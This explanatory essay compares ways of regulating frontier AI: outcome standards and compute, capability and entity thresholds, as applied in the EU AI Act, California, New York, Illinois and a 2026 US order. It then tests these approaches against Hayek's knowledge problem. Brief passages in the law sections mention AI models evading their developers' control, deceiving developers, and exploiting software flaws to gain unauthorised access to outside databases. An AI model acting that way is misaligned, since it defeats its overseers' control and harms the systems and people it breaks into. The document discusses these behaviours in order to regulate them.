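# Regulating AI by outcomes or by thresholds: dispersed knowledge and central evaluation

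## What are outcome standards and thresholds?

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) by setting binding rules for the companies that build AI systems and the people who use them. A rule meant to prevent some harm from AI can take several forms, including outcome standards and thresholds. An outcome standard, called a performance standard in much of the older literature, states the result that companies must achieve or avoid and leaves the method to them. A threshold is a limit fixed in advance, such as an amount of computation or a level of ability on a test, with legal duties attached to whatever lies above it.

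Both ideas are also used outside AI. Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues give the example of cars in *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*. A rule that every new car must meet an emissions limit is an outcome standard. A rule that every new car must carry a specific type of catalytic converter, the device that cleans the exhaust, is a design rule, because it prescribes the means. Outcome standards often include a threshold, such as the number that a car's emissions must stay below. In arguments about AI law, however, "threshold" more often means a number that decides whether the law applies to a company. People who contrast outcomes with thresholds are therefore sometimes comparing a rule about what companies must achieve with a rule about which companies the law covers.

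Most of the argument concerns frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier systems as those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones, so the systems that qualify change as the technology advances. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counted five to ten such firms in the United States. Statutes use other names for roughly the same group, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that the names are not synonyms.

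Suppose a legislature is deciding how to write a law to prevent AI-assisted cyberattacks, meaning break-ins to or sabotage of computer systems in which an AI model does a material part of the work. It particularly fears that someone with little skill will use a model to shut down a hospital chain's computers. This fear is plausible. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, and the model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own.

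### Coverage, duty and judge

Any version of the cyberattack law has to settle who it covers, what they must do, and who decides whether they did it. Schuett and colleagues similarly divide a regulatory regime into a target, requirements and enforcement. People often confuse these questions when they debate regulation. Critics who call training computation a poor measure of danger are usually objecting to how a law decides who it covers, while defenders of outcome standards are usually arguing about what it should require. Both can be right, and a single statute can adopt both views.

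California's SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, used a computation threshold to determine which models it covered and an outcome standard to define their developers' duty of care. As Ball and Ramakrishnan describe it, developers of models above a set amount of training computation would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. The state's attorney general could have sued over a breach, and a court would have decided whether one had occurred.

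Policymakers can agree on one of the three questions and still disagree on the others. CSIS compared nine frameworks and found broad agreement on duties, such as publishing a safety framework and assessing risks, but disagreement over which models to cover and whether outside evaluators must check the work.

### What the developer must do

A design rule in the cyberattack law might require every developer to install a specified filter that blocks requests for working attack code. An inspector can check compliance in an afternoon, but the rule is hard to draft. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that a regulator who writes prescriptive rules must know in advance exactly which actions and outcomes are right. They give the example of a ban on racial variables in AI models, which fails if a model learns to use postal codes to discriminate by race. The filter has a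 similar weakness, because an attacker can split a request into pieces that each look harmless.

An outcome standard would require developers to prevent their models from giving material help to any attack that causes more than, say, $100 million of damage. A developer could then choose among filters, identity checks on customers, monitoring of suspicious accounts, or keeping the model off the market. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) treats this freedom of method as the defining feature, although a tightly worded standard allows less freedom than a loosely worded one.

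An outcome can be realised or predicted. A realised outcome has already happened, as when the hospital's computers went down and the chain lost a known sum. A predicted outcome is an estimate, made before release, of what the model will lead to. Coglianese and colleagues contrast smokestack emissions, which a monitor can record continuously, with the safety of a nuclear plant, which engineers estimate by computer simulation. Regulators cannot directly measure performance against rare catastrophes, so they have to rely on prediction. The article summarises a 2002 workshop of officials and researchers, whose organisers could find no systematic study comparing performance standards with other kinds of rule. It is therefore weak evidence of what works, though it is good evidence of what experienced regulators worry about.

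A version of the cyberattack law based on realised outcomes would normally make the developer liable for damage after an attack, and the prospect of paying makes it careful beforehand. A version based on predicted outcomes would require the developer to show, before release, that the expected damage is tolerable. Rules that apply before harm therefore mostly use predicted outcomes, and rules that apply after it mostly use realised ones, but there are exceptions. A court that hears a negligence claim after the hospital attack will ask what the developer should have foreseen on the day of release, so it is considering predicted outcomes even though the harm has already happened. A regulator that suspends a model after ten small break-ins is acting on realised outcomes before the catastrophe happens.

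Statutes already refer to predicted outcomes. California's SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, became law in 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the law's central term, "catastrophic risk", means a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or very large property damage in a single incident. The listed scenarios include cyberattacks.

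A risk threshold is a numerical limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. In the cyberattack law, it might forbid the release of any model predicted to raise the yearly chance of a $100 million attack by more than one percentage point. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose this kind of rule and cite precedents such as the US aviation standard that the probability of a failure preventing continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. They also concede that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. Despite its name, a risk threshold of this kind is an outcome standard, because it limits a result and lets developers choose how to meet it.

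Management-based regulation requires firms to do their own planning and make their own internal rules in pursuit of a public goal, but fixes neither the method nor the result (Coglianese and Lazer, *Management-Based Regulation*, 2003). Under the cyberattack law, each developer would have to write down how attackers could use its models, test for those uses, choose safeguards, keep records and revise the plan as it learns. Coglianese and Lazer recommend this approach where firms differ widely and regulators cannot easily monitor outputs, and both conditions seem to hold for AI. Coglianese and Crum cite lower toxic pollution in states with planning laws and fewer foodborne illnesses after food-safety planning became mandatory. These results are encouraging but don't settle much for AI, because the hazards of factories and food plants are better understood than those of frontier models.

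### Who falls under the law

A compute threshold applies duties to AI models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts repeatedly during training as it works through data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

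A developer can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each performs per second and the seconds they run. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in a US executive order that President Trump has since rescinded, a developer would need about 10,000 such chips running at full speed for a year. The unit is often confused with a measure of speed. Ball and Ramakrishnan define FLOPs as operations per second, as does CSIS, but a training-compute threshold concerns the total number of operations, which is like a car's mileage rather than its speed.

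The cyberattack law could therefore apply to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a condition that does not mention cyberattacks. Heim and Koessler defend compute as an initial filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, because a developer can estimate it before training starts and a third party, such as the company that rents out the chips, can verify it. They advise against using it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. The rules for counting compute are also disputed. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, while *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that such narrow counts let developers leave out substantial parts of their work.

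A capability threshold is more closely tied to the danger. It is a level of measured or judged ability at which duties or safeguards apply. Ability is usually measured through model evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do. For the cyberattack law, testers might build a replica of a hospital network, give the model access to a computer outside it, and record how far into the network the model gets without human help. A developer whose model reached the patient records would have to add safeguards before release. Some companies already set such thresholds for themselves. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* notes that in OpenAI's internal framework, high cyber capability triggers stronger controls.

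Koessler and colleagues suggest deriving the capability threshold from a risk threshold. The regulator or company first decides how much risk is acceptable, for instance the one percentage point above. It then maps the paths from model to harm: finding a weakness, writing the attack code, getting in, and spreading through the network. Finally, it sets the capability threshold at the level of ability on those steps where the estimated risk would exceed the limit without added safeguards. This threshold is still a proxy, since the harm also depends on how many attackers can get the model and how well hospitals defend themselves.

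Capability thresholds also have a timing problem. Schuett and colleagues point out that developers need to know whether a rule covers them before they have to comply, and abilities can appear unpredictably during training. A duty to secure the computers before training begins cannot depend on what the finished model can do. This is a large part of why lawmakers have used compute to decide who is covered.

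An entity threshold determines which companies a rule covers by looking at features of the company, such as its revenue or its spending on AI, so it doesn't require measuring models. The cyberattack law might cover every firm that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favour this approach, observe that some risks, such as sabotage by an insider, arise from a developer's activities as a whole rather than from a particular model. The obvious drawback is that the threshold misses a small firm with a dangerous model.

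### Who decides whether the developer complied

The legislature could let the developer, a court, a government agency or a private auditor judge whether a system or company meets the rule. If a single body's judgement decides the matter, that body is a central evaluator. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private alternative that a government licenses or recognises to assess AI systems or developers.

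Who decides whether a developer has met a duty, and when, can matter more than how the duty is worded. Two legislatures could pass the same sentence about material help to cyberattacks, but the law would affect developers very differently if one left the decision to a jury after an attack and the other to an agency before release. A legislature can also leave open whether a developer's safety practices are adequate. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, an advocacy document, objects that no existing law requires those practices to address the risks adequately.

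### What the regulator has to know

Each version of the cyberattack law depends on different facts, and those facts become available at different times.

| Version of the law | What the regulator or court must know | When it can know it |
|---|---|---|
| Design rule | Which safeguards stop attackers, across all developers, and for how long | At drafting, if at all |
| Liability for realised harm | That an attack happened, what it cost, which model helped and how much difference the help made | After the attack |
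| Risk threshold | How likely a damaging attack is with the model and without it | Before release, as an estimate |
| Management-based rule | What a serious plan looks like, and whether the company follows it | Throughout |
| Compute threshold | The chips, their speed and the running time | Before and during training |
| Capability threshold | How the model performs on tests, and whether the tests resemble real attacks | During or after training |
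| Entity threshold | The company's accounts | Every year |

Compute and entity thresholds look easy to apply in this list because a handful of companies hold the records, but those records only help the regulator decide where to look. A cyberattack law that only set a threshold would not prevent any attacks. It would also need to impose a duty, which would be as hard to apply as one of the more demanding items in the list.

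Liability lets a court decide after the harm, when more is known. By the time of the trial, the hospital knows its losses, investigators have traced the break-in, and the developer has logs of what its model did. The drawback is that the attack has already happened, and the developer may be judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay for the full harm and so isn't fully deterred by the threat of a lawsuit.

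An outcome standard may still require the government to have detailed knowledge. One participant in the workshop that Coglianese and colleagues summarise warned that a government that must monitor every firm's performance may find itself "essentially running everything again". Another worried that firms whose compliance rests on predictive models would deceive themselves about how safe they were. Management-based rules shift more of the burden to the company, and Coglianese and Crum count it as an advantage that the regulator need not know as much about AI as every firm does. The regulator must still be able to tell whether a firm's plan is genuine or exists only on paper.

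The facts behind the cyberattack law are an example of dispersed knowledge, which is spread among many people, none of whom has all of it. Developers know how their models behave, security staff know which defences are failing, and victims know how much harm an attack does. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a central planner could never gather all such knowledge. However, a regulator does not need all of it, and how much it needs depends on how the legislature writes the law. Which of these forms relies only on knowledge that a central authority can get?

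## Which approach do AI laws take now?

Lawmakers have mostly chosen thresholds that a company can check against its own records, and have required companies above them to write and follow safety plans. Few laws limit the harm that an AI model may cause. The main threshold laws are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A US presidential order of June 2026 instead sets a capability threshold and places no binding duty on developers.

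SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The EU's rules for the most capable models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the beginning of 2027, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November. We have little evidence yet about how any of these laws works in practice, so a comparison has to rely mostly on their wording.

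### Who the laws cover

General-purpose models can do many different tasks, and the AI Act singles out those with "systemic risk". Article 51 ties this label to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Officials would struggle to apply this capability threshold to every new model, so the article adds a presumption that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such capabilities. About a thousand of the A100 chips in Heim and Koessler's example, running at full speed, would take a year to do that much computation.

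A company that puts a model on the EU market, which the Act calls a provider, must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. In the notice, the provider can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For example, a company whose training run went badly might point to poor test results. The provider, which knows the model best, has to make this argument, and the Commission can reject it.

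The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, its training data, its test results and how many businesses use it. The threshold is therefore only a starting point, and the Commission needs enough expertise to judge exceptions above and below it.

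California's threshold is ten times higher and allows no exceptions of this kind. SB 53, archived in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes further training of an existing model through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it is broader than the one Heim and Koessler favour.

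SB 53 also adds an entity threshold. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue, is a "large frontier developer" and has most of the duties. A smaller company that trains an equally large model must still publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents, but it doesn't have to write a safety plan. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that California may then need another law.

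New York uses the same two numbers. An amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 introduced them and brought the act closer to California's, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI, but some are forging ahead* (2026) describes an Illinois bill, then awaiting the governor's signature, that borrowed from both states.

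Any fixed threshold may need updating as the technology changes, and the laws differ on who can update it. The Commission can amend the EU threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. Its first review is due by 1 January 2027, and further reviews are due every year after that. Under the statute, the department is to aim for simple definitions that a company can apply before it starts training and that outsiders can verify. Those criteria favour compute and revenue over capability tests, whether or not compute is a good measure of danger. In New York, the office that runs the RAISE Act will include any recommended changes in a yearly report starting in 2028.

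### What covered developers must do

Most of the duties are management-based. SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that covers ten subjects, including how the company protects unreleased models from theft, when it uses outside assessors and how it responds to incidents. The company must review the framework every year and justify any material change within 30 days.

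One of the ten subjects is how the company defines thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Californian law therefore includes capability thresholds, but each developer writes its own. The framework provisions also set no minimum level of safeguards. If a developer wanted to release a model that could break into hospital networks, it would have to explain how it assessed that ability and what it did about it, but these provisions would not forbid the release.

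The harm that the frameworks must address is narrow. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk involves a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people or causes property losses above $1 billion. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
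- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The attack on a hospital chain could easily fall outside this definition. The cyberattack category would not apply if an attacker with little skill supervised the model throughout, however large the damage. It would probably apply if the attacker gave one instruction and left the model to work alone, provided the casualties or losses were high enough.

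Incident reporting rules are similarly narrow. A Californian developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone's life is in imminent danger. *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), notes that AI models have recently exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. As the statute is worded, a developer would not have to report such a break-in unless it injured someone, caused catastrophic losses, or involved the model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. Regulators would therefore not learn from these reports about many incidents that could be useful to them.

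New York's duties closely resemble California's but are somewhat stricter. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California's text requires one that describes how the developer "approaches" it. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* interprets the law as a sign that regulators care less about dictating how companies achieve safety than about making them show publicly that they have considered the risks.

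The EU's AI Act imposes broader duties. Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to test it, including by attacking it as an adversary would. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Systemic risk covers serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, so an attack on hospitals would qualify much more easily than under California's law.

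The duty to mitigate is the closest thing in these laws to an outcome standard, because it concerns the risk itself as well as the plan for managing it. But the Act doesn't specify how much risk may remain. Providers can demonstrate compliance through a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Under the code, each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. A provider that doesn't sign has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. In practice, companies propose the risk threshold, and the Commission decides whether to accept it.

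### The "trust but verify" argument

California's legislature worries about catastrophe but lets companies write their own rules. Its reasoning comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of academics and policy experts prepared at Governor Newsom's request after he vetoed SB 1047. The report proposed principles "rooted in an ethos of 'trust but verify'", and the findings at the start of SB 53 cite the group's work.

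Singer and colleagues explain that the law lets frontier companies design their own risk management because they hold much of the relevant technical expertise, but makes them disclose the evidence behind it so that government bodies can check their claims. According to the guide, lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Disclosure is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence that a later legislature can use to write stricter rules.

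This reasoning also has support outside California. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

This is a good argument against design rules but a weaker one against outcome standards, which also leave the method to the company. Unlike liability for realised harm, disclosure lets the government learn something before the harm happens. The drawback is that the law no longer requires a good result.

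California's law also covers the "trust" part more fully than the "verify" part. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required developers to undergo annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, which would have given the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final act does not require these audits. Developers may black out parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must keep the full versions for five years. A false statement about risk breaks the law unless the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

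A company that risks a penalty for breaking its own framework also has a reason to promise little or be vague. Publication gives it a reason to make stronger and clearer promises, since customers, journalists and rival companies can compare the frameworks and embarrass the company with the weakest one. It isn't clear which incentive is stronger.

Singer and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They write that California will need to strengthen its evaluation system and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Some of them are close to the policy they assess. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report, has since joined Anthropic, and another contributor now works for the Office of Emergency Services. Their guide is therefore better evidence of what the approach is meant to do than of whether it works. The office will publish its first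 summary of incident reports, anonymised and aggregated, in 2027.

### Who judges compliance

The EU has created a central evaluator. The Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents from a provider, test a model or appoint independent experts to test it, and require the provider to reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some of the Commission's decisions will depend on whether a provider followed its own framework. Others will require the AI Office to judge for itself whether a model's remaining risk is too high, which takes far more technical knowledge.

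SB 53 creates no equivalent. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company in the top tier, that maximum equals 0.2% of a year's revenue. The cases will mostly be about whether a company published what it had to, told the truth and followed its own framework. A court can decide these questions from documents and witnesses, without judging whether the framework was any good.

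New York's RAISE Act creates something closer to a regulator, an office within the state's Department of Financial Services funded by a levy on the large developers it oversees. To operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply only to large frontier developers, not to smaller ones that break the law by failing to report an incident.

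The office is still very new. In September 2026, local radio station WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported the appointment of the office's first full-time employee, who joined department staff already working on the law. The state has since opened a registration portal, and on 17 November the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

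New York has also founded a research centre at Binghamton University with $55 million in donations and capital. The Paypers reports that the centre will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help the office review companies' frameworks. This could make New York the first US state where officials regularly judge the content of a safety plan. However, the act's penalties cover a failure to follow a framework but not a framework that is too weak, so a critical review might have no legal consequence unless the office uses its power to make rules.

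Illinois's SB 315 has requirements similar to those in the other two states and adds safety compliance audits by independent private auditors, beginning in 2028. These audits can catch a company that ignores its own plan, but if the auditors check only compliance, a company can pass by following a poor plan.

### The federal order

The US government has taken almost the opposite approach to the states. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has no compute or revenue threshold. It directs several agencies to build a classified set of tests for the cyber abilities of AI models and to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, makes that determination after consulting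 other officials.

Coverage therefore depends on measured capability and on the judgement of one official. Because the threshold is classified, developers can't look it up in advance and outsiders can't check whether the NSA has set it sensibly. The order tries to deal with the first problem by letting developers ask the government whether a model under development qualifies.

Developers may choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to select those partners. They can decline to take part without breaking any rule. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release.

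The rest of the order mostly concerns defence and crime. It creates a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can find software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. It also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This directive responds to outcomes, but it targets the attacker, not the model's developer.

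State laws require companies to publish their plans but let them set the capability thresholds themselves. Under the order's voluntary standard, the government sets the threshold in secret, and companies don't have to do anything. The standard therefore only slightly resembles the state model, though Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) describes the two as similar.

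In an earlier order, Trump directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome". He also threatened to withhold some federal grants. As of June 2026, the Los Angeles Times had found no indication that the administration had sued a state or withheld money under the order. That month, two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would suspend certain state laws on AI development for three years and set up a national version of the states' approach. The newspaper reported that key members of both parties had harshly criticized the draft. Such a law would change who enforces the duties, but it would probably keep them management-based.

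### How the laws compare

| Measure | Who it covers | What they must do | Who judges | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | General-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, unless the provider rebuts the presumption, plus models the Commission designates | Test models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report incidents, secure the model | The Commission, through its AI Office | In force, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |
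| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Write, publish and follow a framework, and report incidents within 15 days | The attorney general and the courts | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | Similar to California, plus registration and 72-hour incident reports | A state office, the attorney general and the courts | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
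| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of large advanced models | Similar to California, plus independent audits | Private auditors for the audits | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Federal order of June 2026 | Models above a classified level of cyber ability | Nothing compulsory; developers may offer early access | The director of the NSA decides which models qualify | Issued; participation is voluntary |

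The state laws use outcomes, such as 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, to define which disasters developers must plan for. They don't punish developers for exceeding those figures. A company could publish a thorough framework, follow it and still contribute to a catastrophe without violating SB 53, but it could face a penalty for skipping its annual review even if it harmed nobody.

State legislators tried stronger versions, such as the duty of reasonable care in SB 1047. A bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The March 2026 amendment replaced that text before it took effect and dropped the ban. SB 53 mentions "due care" only in its opening findings, as something collective safety will partly depend on.

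The Los Angeles Times attributes the wider retreat to governors who thought earlier bills were too burdensome for the industry. This political explanation leaves open whether outcome standards would have worked. Both abandoned duties would have required a court to decide how much care or risk was reasonable for a technology that few judges or officials understand well.

Negligence law, an older outcome standard, still applies. Victims cannot sue under the RAISE Act, but the act preserves their rights under other laws. If an AI-assisted attack disabled a New York hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the AI's developer for negligence, and the developer could argue that someone else was responsible.

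## Can a central authority gather the knowledge that AI regulation needs?

California and New York let developers write their own safety plans, partly because developers know more than officials about their models. Some critics go further and argue that no government can learn enough about AI to regulate it well, however many experts it hires. They usually rely on Hayek's argument against socialist planning, in which a government board decides what a whole economy produces. Whether this also applies to AI law depends on how the argument works.

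### Hayek's argument about prices

In the first half of the twentieth century, economists argued over whether a planning board could replace markets. Ludwig von Mises claimed that an advanced economy could not do without market prices. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) recounts Oskar Lange's reply that the board could set prices itself and correct them by trial and error. The board would raise the price of tin if it ran short and lower the price if tin piled up in warehouses.

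Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that economists had misunderstood the problem of allocating resources, because in a real economy no single mind has all the relevant facts. If one did, allocation would be a matter of logic, and economists know how to solve such problems. The planner would move resources until the marginal rate of substitution between any two goods, meaning how much of one is worth giving up for a little more of the other, was the same in every use. Suppose a kilo of tin is worth two kilos of copper to a cannery and five to a radio factory. If the factory gives the cannery three kilos of copper for a kilo of tin, both are better off.

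Hayek conceded that a group of well-chosen experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, although choosing them well would still be a problem. He was more interested in knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which vessels are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which flat has just become available. Such knowledge quickly goes out of date. When one supplier fails to deliver, another has to step in at once, and a board that waited for a full report would act too late.

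People can't simply send this knowledge to the board as statistics either, because compiling a statistic means lumping together things that differ in location, quality and other details, and the right decision may depend on those details. Later writers add that some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning people can use it without being able to put it fully into words. For example, a hospital's network engineer may sense that the traffic looks wrong before she can explain why.

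Hayek concluded that decisions should be left to the "man on the spot". That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices were enough. Prices let people act on dispersed knowledge without anyone collecting it. If a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises, so canneries use less tin and other firms produce more of its substitutes. Few of them need to know what caused the shortage.

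This argument compares two ways of using knowledge and doesn't prove that markets always use it well. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* cites the economists Bowles, Kirman and Sethi, who interpret Hayek's market as an algorithm whose success depends on institutions, competition and the type of knowledge involved. The paper's simulation of central and decentralised planning can't settle the dispute, because it compares ways of processing information without requiring each institution to discover the same unknown facts.

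### Rules for a future nobody knows

Hayek later made another objection to planning. Even if a government could collect everything that people know, it couldn't discover some facts until after a rule took effect. In essays from 1965 to 1978, he criticised "constructivist rationalism", the belief that people can design institutions by working out all their effects in advance. Lee (2023), in *Beyond APA Section 553*, an article about how US agencies make rules, calls dispersed knowledge a spatial problem, because the facts exist but many people hold them, whereas Hayek's later objection concerns time.

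Before voting on the cyberattack law, the legislature could question every developer, every hospital's security team and a few former hackers. It still couldn't find out how attackers would respond to a mandatory filter, because the attackers haven't decided yet. They might find a way round it, switch to a foreign model or give up.

Lee connects this problem with the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. Under risk, people know how likely each outcome is, as an insurer roughly does with house fires. Under uncertainty they don't, usually because the situation is too unusual to compare with past cases. A risk threshold treats the danger as a risk in Knight's sense. If the danger is really an uncertainty, a developer's estimate may look precise but will rest mostly on judgement.

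Lee suggests that agencies still make rules, but treat each new one as a reasonable first step and expect to correct it.

### Why regulating differs from planning

Hayek's argument works best when prices reflect the costs that matter. When tin becomes scarce, the people who use it pay more. But when a customer uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, neither the customer nor the developer automatically pays for the cancelled operations. Economists call this an externality, a side effect on outsiders that the price doesn't include. The hospital knows what it lost, but that knowledge gives the developer no financial reason to be more careful with the next model.

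So a market won't necessarily control harm just because knowledge is dispersed. Hayek seems to have accepted this. Lee quotes the legal scholar Andrew Koppelman, who reads Hayek as allowing the state to regulate externalities such as pollution and to ban fraud, as long as it has clear evidence that the market has failed. Liability can also make developers pay for harm they cause to others while leaving them free to use their own knowledge.

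The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *With Data, Will Regulators Show Humility or Hubris?* (2015) argues that online reviews have made many consumer protection rules less necessary, because people can now learn from one another's experience. This applies to harm that the customer suffers. A hospital that buys a bad AI scheduling tool, for example, will probably warn other hospitals. Reviews are unlikely to reveal harm to other people, because an attacker who gets good hacking advice from a model has no reason to complain about it.

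A regulator also needs to know less than a planner. A planning board would have to set quantities for a vast number of goods, while the cyberattack law only has to reduce one kind of damage. Finding the best balance between less damage and more useful AI would require far more knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which applies Hayek's argument to AI legislation, points out that a law designed to maximise general welfare would require scientific information and knowledge of individuals' circumstances and preferences. The legislature would have to know, for example, how much each legitimate security tester values the requests that a filter would block. Hayek's argument is therefore a stronger objection to laws that try to set the right amount of AI use than to laws against a specific harm.

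### Can governments collect dispersed knowledge?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who once ran the White House office that reviews federal rules, thinks governments can collect enough knowledge to be useful. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Knowledge Problem* (2014), he agrees with Hayek that officials don't know what individuals know, but still wants them to measure whether a rule does more good than harm. Agencies can invite the public to comment on a proposed rule, or compare the forecasts for old rules with what happened. Sunstein's favourite method is the randomised trial, and in a later essay, *We Test An Imagined Regulatory Future* (2022), he again calls advance testing the most promising approach.

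Trials could work well for common harms. A regulator worried about AI voice-cloning scams could require banks in some randomly chosen regions to delay large transfers, then compare customers' losses there with losses elsewhere. But catastrophic attacks are too rare for this, because a trial long enough to measure them would probably outlast the models it was meant to test.

The weakness of public comments is that some people can afford to send much better ones. Lee cites an estimate that a single comment letter can cost $100,000 or more. The companies a rule will bind have the money and private information to write such letters, and the law doesn't require them to give a balanced account. They can also sue if the agency overlooks an important point, so they have a reason to flood it with technical detail. Wendy Wagner, another legal scholar, calls this "information capture". Lee adds that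 it doesn't always happen, since non-profit groups also send comments and agencies employ their own scientists and economists.

The economics blog Knowledge Problem replied to Sunstein that his reforms improve how officials review rules but not how agencies learn from day to day. A dissatisfied diner can go to another restaurant, while someone dissatisfied with the Department of Motor Vehicles has few alternatives, so agencies get weaker feedback than businesses. The blog also criticises Sunstein for treating all knowledge as data. Sunstein had called it a "mystification" to claim that statistics can't take account of time and place. He was right that they often can, as a hospital's minute-by-minute network records do, but nobody can compile statistics from what an engineer knows but can't express. Sunstein's *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2015) concedes that cost-benefit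 analysis faces an obvious objection when agencies lack the knowledge they need and can't obtain it.

The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule argues that dispersed knowledge can be a reason for more central coordination. People who know their own area well may not notice how their decisions affect others, and prices don't always reveal those effects. Vermeule also thinks that Hayek compared an ideal market with an unrealistically ignorant government. Real agencies employ people with long experience of particular industries, but each agency has only part of the relevant information. US agencies are numerous, differ greatly in structure and frequently change leaders, so Vermeule doubts that they will coordinate well without a central office to review their work.

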